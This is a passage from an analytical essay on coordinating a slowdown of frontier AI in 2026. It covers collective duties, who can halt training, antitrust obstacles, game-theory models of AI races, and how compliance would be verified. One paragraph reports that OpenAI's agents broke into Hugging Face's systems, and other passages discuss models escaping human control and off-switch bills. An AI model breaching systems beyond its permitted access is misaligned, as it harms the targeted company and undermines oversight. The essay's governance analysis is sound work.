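Humanity meets none of the three conditions. Scientists can assess the risks, but eight billion people have no procedure for adopting that assessment as their own, no agreed goal, and nobody to carry out their decisions. The United Nations comes closest, but the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions.

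### Whether a group that cannot act can have a duty

Many philosophers hold that only agents can have duties. A duty is a demand that somebody do something, and there is no point in making demands of a party that can't understand and respond to them. If these philosophers are right, "humanity must slow AI" is either false or shorthand for the duties of particular people and institutions.

The American philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even an unorganised collection of people can sometimes be responsible. In one of her examples, three strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding to death. They could free him only by working together, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Held concludes that they are responsible for failing to form a group that could choose a method. When the right action is obvious to any reasonable person, she also holds such a collection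 responsible for not taking it.

The right pace for AI is not obvious, so the September call resembles the case of the quarrelling rescuers. On Held's view, the people involved would have a duty to create something that can decide. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* were arguably trying to do this when they asked for tools for slowing down before anyone had agreed to use them.

Eight billion people can't organise themselves in a minute, though, as three people in a street can. The philosopher Bill Wringe defends duties of humanity as a whole by separating the party that has an obligation from the people to whom it is addressed. Only the people addressed need to be agents. Humanity could therefore have an obligation to keep AI under control, while the demand is addressed to legislators, chief executives, engineers and voters, who each have to do their part.

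The philosopher Stephanie Collins reaches much the same conclusions about what people should do, but without relying on a duty held by humanity. On her account, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act. The two views differ mainly over cases where everyone makes a reasonable effort and no institution results. Someone who follows Wringe can still say that humanity has left an obligation unmet, while on Collins's account it is hard to find anyone who has. The disagreement changes little for a reader of Amodei's essay, because on either view the people with the most influence over new institutions, including Amodei, have the most to do.

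### Who can stop what

The table shows who could stop some part of frontier AI development at the beginning of December 2026.

| Who | What they can stop | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Company boards and executives | Their own training runs and releases, almost at once | Rivals carry on, and investors or staff may rebel |
| US Congress | Any training or release in the United States, by passing a law | It has not passed one, and the President can veto it |
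| US President and agencies | Exports of advanced chips | No general power to block a model, and federal testing is voluntary |
| US states | Some conduct by companies that do business there | Congress could override state laws |
| European Commission | The sale of a model in the EU | It cannot stop training elsewhere |
| Courts | A particular practice by a particular company | Somebody has to sue and to win under existing law |
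| Chip suppliers | Deliveries of new chips | Chips already installed keep running, and refusing customers is expensive |
| Staff | Their own work, and a company's if enough of them refuse together | Most would have to act at the same time |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing directly, though they can publish what they find | The company can withdraw their access |

Executives can act fastest, but each controls only one company. Congress could bind every company that trains models in the United States, but it usually takes months or years to act. Nobody in the table can order a Chinese company to stop training.

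Chip suppliers have the widest reach because so few companies make the most advanced chips. Governments can use that reach through export controls, if they enforce them. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026) of the AI Accountability Project writes that the US Commerce Department took no action for a year on the case of Megaspeed, a company at the centre of a chip-smuggling scandal.

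Staff have more power than they have used. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* included several chief scientists, and a frontier company could hardly keep its pace if they and their teams stopped work. The signatories instead asked a government for help. Days before Amodei's essay, one Anthropic employee resigned, saying that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as Murphy (2026) recalls in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. A single resignation has little effect on a training schedule. Staff are probably also losing leverage. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because AI now does a larger share of the work, so a strike in two years may interrupt much less than one would today.

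### What happened between July and December 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Altman said in the summer that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that AI development might need pacing to give society time to "harden around" new capabilities.

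OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause, which shows that a company can stop. But it was reacting to a failure of its own agents, so the pause doesn't show that a company would accept a slower pace for a year while others caught up.

**12 September.** The first of Amodei's three steps was the only one Anthropic could take alone, because the other two were limits agreed among companies and then among governments. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators, from organisations such as METR, work inside the company with desks, badges, laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products, and they could publish what they found. Amodei hoped that slowing down would give alignment researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical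 capabilities, but Anthropic's pledge did not limit how fast it would develop them.

Altman matched the pledge within a day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*) but promised nothing. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides, which he thought were worth accepting to keep people confident in American AI companies. So the part of the plan that each company could carry out alone spread very quickly, while the part that required them to act together led to talks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

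**21–23 September.** OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). President Trump had no interest in slowing down. At the UN General Assembly that week, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

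The leaders who pressed hardest for control mostly govern countries without a frontier company, and Guterres has no regulator under him. But those countries can still close their own markets to AI companies. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI systems and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Finland can't stop a training run in Texas, but an American company would stand to lose a lot of customers if the whole EU threatened to close its market.

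On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The President gathered the heads of the leading companies for the signing a week after the UN meeting, which suggests that the American government could have brought the industry together to agree on a slower pace if it had wanted to.

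On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and they will take control in January 2027. Kornbluh thinks voters made clear that they want the government to step in, though they were voting on many other things. A bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

Later that month Amodei set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the building of its successors, and pacing of the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as adding that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then, and it took what Amodei calls first steps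 towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still regards stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable. But while in September he had mostly wanted governments to support coordination and require evaluators, he was now asking Congress to limit the speed of all AI companies, including his own.

Kornbluh lists several bills that members of Congress had started on by the end of November. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make the largest developers keep a working off switch. Another bill would bar developers from releasing a model, or using it widely themselves, until government-assigned testers had checked it. In California, an expert report for Governor Gavin Newsom recommends letting the state order a dangerous model shut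 down.

None of these proposals is yet law. The federal testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. In late November he did threaten action by a federal agency, to make "Super Intelligence" the technology's mandatory name.

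### Why competition law gets in the way

The companies could agree to pace themselves without waiting for Congress, but they would risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from making such agreements. Four American consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products.

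The lawsuit rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, under the *rule of reason*. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A classic example is an agreement among competitors to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles.

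Even under the rule of reason, a safety defense might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

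How a pause works affects the risk. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once the problem is under control. It comes in several versions:

- If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because nobody has agreed to anything.
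- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still reduces another company's output.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court may well treat it as illegal per se.

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make rivals trust a pause, but they are also good evidence of an agreement. The consumers' lawsuit shows how little evidence it takes to bring a case. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They use Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver as evidence that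 the companies knew the risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

Some lawyers think the companies exaggerate the obstacle. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse". Both have a point about safety research and shared warnings, which needn't limit anybody's output. They seem less likely to be right about an agreement on speed, which would limit output by design. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July wouldn't settle whether companies could agree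 on speed, because its exemption, as Mills describes it, would cover sharing threat information.

An American waiver would also leave the companies exposed in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that it informally protects standards agreed among competitors only if they concern sustainability.

Felstead's preferred solution is a statute that makes every frontier developer stop when a model crosses a defined threshold, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. In June, before members of Congress began drafting the autumn's bills, he thought such a law unlikely in the near term. A statute would also be more legitimate, because a legislature would set the limit on output and voters could remove its members. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although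 the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

### Whether companies should set their own pace

Karpf objects to leaving the matter to companies, however sincere their leaders are. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". According to Kornbluh, Anthropic then went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, after warning investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

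Karpf's sharpest criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, they would depend on the people they were checking, but if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

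Amodei argues for starting voluntarily because good practice spreads, which he calls a *race to the top*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Altman's prompt reply about evaluators is a good example, and the White House accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. Voluntary steps also don't need a majority in Congress. In *I take responsibility*, in Constantin (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's record by pointing out that it held its Mythos model back for four months.

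That was a real sacrifice, but a company can keep improving a model it hasn't released, so delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow development. Mowshowitz objects more broadly to the race to the top. Amodei admits that it works best for the company in the lead, so Anthropic has to race for capabilities too, which encourages others to do the same. This is a poor trade if the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes.

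The events of 2026 suggest that companies will readily copy one another's inspections, but they give much less reason to expect companies to limit their speed voluntarily. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead writes that no company paused.

Karpf is therefore right that voluntary steps can't be the whole plan, and since November Amodei has agreed, at least enough to ask for a law. Voluntary steps can still be useful while Congress argues. Evaluators already working inside Anthropic will learn what access they need and what a company can hide from them, and legislators could write those lessons into the rules. The problem of paying evaluators also has a known solution. American national banks pay fees to a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller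 of the Currency, which hires the examiners and decides where to send them. Frontier companies could pay for their evaluators in the same way, without being able to choose or dismiss them.

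## Working out whether rivals will hold back together

Until Congress passes a law, each American company has to guess what its rivals will do, and even with a law it would still have to guess about developers in China. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how confident a company would need to be that its rivals would slow down too before slowing down made sense, and when no amount of confidence would be enough.

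### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pace or race. The scores in the table combine profits with the risk of disaster, and Company A's score comes first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a *stag hunt*. Each company does better by pacing if the other paces, and by racing if the other races. The outcomes where both pace and where both race are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither company could gain by changing only its own choice.

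Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability p. Pacing then gives A an average score of 4p, and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better only if p is above 2/3, so a company that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival pacing should still race.

This gets harder with more companies. Suppose there are five, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races. A company should then pace only if the chance that all four others pace is above 2/3. If they decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least 90 per cent likely to pace, because 0.9⁴ is about 2/3. With ten companies the figure is 96 per cent. Only companies near the frontier count, though, since one two years behind can train at full speed for a while without threatening anyone's lead.

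If the lone racer's score rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes better whatever the other company does, and the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. A company that is certain its rival will pace still gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing, so trust no longer helps. Both companies race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pacing.

A law that took 3 points from any company that raced would help. A lone racer would get 2 points and two racers would get −1 each, so both companies would pace without having to trust each other. Repeating the choice every year can also help, if each company would respond to a year of racing by racing forever. A company that raced first would gain 1 point that year but lose 2 in every later year, so pacing is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. This threat fails if a year of racing is enough to win for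 good, or if the rival notices too late.

### Which game the AI race resembles

People who favour racing often argue that if one company or country doesn't build advanced AI, a worse one will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that this wrongly treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the same objection about races between states in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate if the other did, so the states face a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt.

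The disagreement is about how much a player scores by racing while the others hold back. Companies' current racing can't settle it, because in both games everyone races when they expect the others to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to develop it with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba made that plan while American companies were racing, so it doesn't show what the company, or the Chinese government, would do if the American companies stopped.

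It is more useful to know what people would do if everyone else held back. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered a question about whether he would call for a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. "I think so," he said (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei agreed, saying, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." Hassabis's answer fits a stag hunt, while Amodei's wording fits either game, because in both everyone prefers a general pause to a general race.

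Such statements are weak evidence, however, because a company that intends to race would also have a reason to say what Hassabis said. If its rivals pace, it scores 3 instead of 2 in the stag hunt and 5 instead of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma. Accepting a limit on speed before rivals do, or lobbying for a law with heavy penalties, would be more convincing because either would hurt a company that planned to race.

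*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives an exact test for which game two governments are playing. Each country chooses between developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human mental work, at a normal pace or at a faster and riskier one. The first to succeed gets a benefit A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c. Compared with both keeping the normal pace, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if c is larger.

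Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and the slower country would still win a quarter of the time. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.25 × 80 = 20 points. A shared harm of 10 points would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, but a harm of 30 would make cooperation stable. Sharing the benefits of AI would also help, by narrowing the gap between A and B. But even at high risk, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because once a rival has accelerated, a country that holds back suffers the full harm anyway and is less likely to win.

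Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and benefits, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. If one government's scores fit a prisoner's dilemma and the other's fit a stag hunt, the first will race whatever happens and the second will race in response. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown suggests that he puts A − B well above c. As long as he does, persuading Beijing that the danger is real would not be enough to get both governments to hold back.

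A penalty is also harder to arrange between states. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. This seems right about fines, although Abraham and colleagues' formula also allows for sharing benefits. Congress could therefore get American companies out of a prisoner's dilemma, but the United States and China probably can't hold back together unless they are already in a stag hunt or come to believe that they are.

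### How rivalry erodes safety

So far each player has had only two choices, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI is safe, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. The *enmity* e is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

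Suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk to the one win in n that the team would have had anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

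The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | No team knows any team's capability | Every team knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

These percentages apply only to the model's imaginary teams, but the direction of each effect is informative. Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity, when there are more teams (in the cases shown) and, more surprisingly, when every team knows every team's capability. With that knowledge, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second, so its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, and it takes almost no precautions when the teams are almost level.

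Each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so none can use information about its rivals to respond when one speeds up. The result therefore may not be a good argument against letting rivals inspect one another.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that point a disaster can end both companies' profits. The companies care only about profit, which makes cooperation harder than if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

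At low risk, the companies can't sustain pacing. At high risk, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestricted racing isn't, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival kept going. At medium risk, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. The boundaries between these levels depend on how fast safety research advances. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company's own progress raises its profit at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Risk is then medium when the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. If safety advances at 90 per cent of the maximum speed, the medium range is 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes AI safer and also makes a slowdown easier to sustain.

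Companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell, so a rival may not discover a secret sprint until months later. In the medium range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Suppose the agreed pace is half the maximum and a company cheats for six months before anyone finds out. It will then be three months of full-speed work ahead, and it can keep that lead even if its rival starts racing at once. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, which is a better argument for Amodei's first step than the example it sets. But they would have to quickly tell the rival, or somebody the rival trusts, what they saw.

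Better monitoring doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that can't restart once they stop, each suspecting that the other may never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, and if it is high, they very probably stop. At moderate trust, slightly better monitoring can prevent an early stop, because each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Much faster monitoring makes an early stop possible again. Letting companies reverse a pause should reduce this problem by making it less risky to stop first.

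### What a lead changes between states

The United States and China may not be equally close to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Roussel and colleagues model a race in which one state may be ahead. (Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence.) They assume, based on surveys of experts, that the winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from that catastrophe, C, on the same scale.

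Suppose first that the states are level, that the winner takes everything, and that a small advantage usually decides the race. The formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause. This is Trust, the stag hunt again.
- Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. This is Safe Harmony.

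When one state is ahead, a fourth world, Subversion, becomes possible. If the leader would win 90 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, it does better to pause once C is above about 1, even if its rival races. The state behind does better to race until C reaches about 3.7, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. Opponents of an American slowdown fear this outcome, so their argument is strongest when catastrophe is bad enough to make the leader pause but not the state behind. If C were 5, both would pause as long as each trusted the other.

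Restraint also becomes more attractive when states are less certain which of them would win, or when the prize is smaller. If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the benefit, the level states need a C of only 0.8 to leave Preemption. Another RAND analysis, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

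Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety summits that followed. Trump has since reversed that order. Public worry may have grown, but in this model a state moves from one world to another only if the fears of whoever decides for it change.

### When one mistake is enough

A slowdown can also fail among companies that all want the best for humanity. Suppose ten companies could each launch a powerful model that would do more harm than good. Each tests it independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one launches.

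Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The most optimistic member of a large group decides what happens, even if the group's average judgement is excellent. The paper gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who was one of many people able to bring wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 he brought a dozen or two, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

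Under their proposed *principle of conformity*, people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could first share their evidence and reasoning. They could also consider that anyone who is alone in wanting to go ahead has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people are able to act, each should require an estimated benefit as large as the typical error in their estimates.

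The 40 per cent figure assumes that the companies make independent mistakes. If they all relied on the same faulty test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a launch could be close to 5 per cent. But competition would raise that chance, because a company that is losing customers has a reason to read an unclear test result as good news.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent has mostly helped society, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new product. The objection is less persuasive for a model that might escape human control, because people could usually still correct past mistakes.

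The curse can also block good agreements. If ten governments must all approve a good treaty, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 40 per cent of the time. A rule that lets anyone stop a launch prevents some useful launches as well as reckless ones. For frontier models, requiring the approval of several independent evaluators would therefore be better than giving every company a veto.

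### Publics and the race inside a race

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as one player, although many people inside it are playing their own games. In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a *two-level game*. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each must get legislators, interest groups and voters at home to accept the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that a country would accept its *win-set*. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their countries' win-sets overlap.

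This gives the public some influence over the race even though it doesn't take part in the negotiations. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so an American win-set might include a fairly strict slowdown. But a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and Republican voters are more divided than Democrats about making companies slow down. A president could sign a treaty in good faith and still fail to get it ratified, which Putnam called *involuntary defection*. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1998 and never ratified it. Chinese negotiators would have to consider the risk of failed ratification as well as the risk of cheating.

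A small win-set can also be an advantage. An American negotiator could truthfully say that the Senate would never accept a treaty without inspections. China's leaders would find it harder to claim that their legislature limited what they could agree to, though the army and the large technology companies might limit them in less visible ways.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, describes a race between companies inside a race between states. American companies and officials oppose binding rules mainly by arguing that China would win. Landemore and Tang argue that if the race between states ends, the race at home "loses cover", because the companies no longer have that excuse. They regard both races as stag hunts, where assurance that the others will hold back matters more than coercion by a world power.

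Landemore and Tang are right that the two races feed each other, but ending the race with China would remove only one of the companies' reasons to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete for customers. Landemore and Tang also say that no hunter prefers the hare, which for AI means that no company or country prefers a temporary lead to a shared slowdown. If even one important player does prefer the lead, assurance that the others will hold back won't be enough. Their account works best if a country first limits its own companies by law, because its offer to other countries would then be more believable.

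*Pacing the Frontier* may have given companies a little assurance about one another. John Schulman wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. In a stag hunt, each hunter who wants to cooperate needs to know that the others want to too, and that they all know this about one another. The signatures are public, so staff at every frontier company can see that many of their counterparts want the option of slowing down.

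### What people do in experiments

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an influential experiment on shared danger, with climate change in mind. They put 180 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Each group had to raise €120, so a fair share was €20 per student. If the group reached the target, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they risked losing it all.

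| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 90 per cent, members of a group kept €20 each if they all paid their share, and would have kept an average of €4 each if none of them had paid. Half of the groups still failed, some of them narrowly. Cooperation is more likely when everyone understands a danger and wants to avoid it, but it isn't guaranteed.

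In a 2012 experiment, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether groups of ten would contribute enough chips to prevent a catastrophe when they didn't know exactly how many were needed. Most groups succeeded when they knew they needed 150 chips, but when the number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, contributions fell so far that catastrophe was almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference. People have a strong reason to contribute when they know the threshold, because one missing contribution can ruin everyone. If the threshold is uncertain, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since each contribution changes the risk only slightly. In a second study, in 2014, groups often cooperated when the range was narrow enough.

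AI is much closer to the uncertain case, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it. A treaty could set a limit on computing power, but each government would know that going slightly over it might do no harm. Research that showed more precisely which capabilities are dangerous could therefore also help governments cooperate.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an AI race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the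 last.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 per cent than with one of 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly 80 per cent higher after an opponent's Unsafe move. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, and players who were behind took more risks, much like the state that is behind in Subversion. Because they found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them. The setback also hit only one player, so the experiment shows how people behave in a race but gives little evidence about a catastrophe that would hit everyone.

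We can't use the success rates of students playing for €40 to estimate how likely the United States and China are to cooperate. A 50 per cent success rate in the laboratory doesn't mean a treaty has a 50 per cent chance. A student decides alone in about an hour and loses a little money at worst. A government has advisers, intelligence services and years of dealings with its rival, and it can negotiate new rules when the existing ones don't work. It also has to satisfy voters or generals, whom the experiments left out.

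Comparisons between groups in the same experiment are more useful, because the groups differed only in the risk or in what they knew. If people struggle to cooperate around an uncertain threshold when the rules are simple and nobody can hide a contribution, governments with secret laboratories are unlikely to find it easier. The effect of falling behind also seems likely to apply outside the experiments, at least to companies, whose leaders can decide quickly and watch each other closely.

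### What a rival would have to see

In both the company and the state models, a threat to resume racing can discourage cheating only if the other side can detect the cheating. The evidence inspectors would need depends on the kind of pacing. A limit on computing power is the easiest to check, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and a few suppliers know where they sent the most advanced chips. But inspectors would also have to tell a training run from ordinary use of a model, and better algorithms could produce a stronger model on the same chips. Checking a safety standard requires access to the model, including versions the company hasn't released. Checking a cap on progress requires regular tests of the best internal models and some measure of how much research AI is doing on its own.

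All of this would expose trade secrets and perhaps military secrets. Inspectors could reveal less by reporting only whether a company had stayed within the limit. That would also reduce the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams cut safety precautions after learning exactly how close their rivals are.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons show how long rivals can take to work out whether they will hold back together. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts now have two years to write a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

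Those talks face the same difficulty as an agreement on pacing would, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one with a human operator and differ only in its software. They also work by consensus, so any government can block a decision. If 100 governments each independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of them all agreeing would be only 37 per cent. An agreement on pacing could start with two governments and a handful of companies, so 13 years is probably too pessimistic. But Amodei hoped that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two, and even talks five times as fast would take longer than that.

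### Whom a rival would believe

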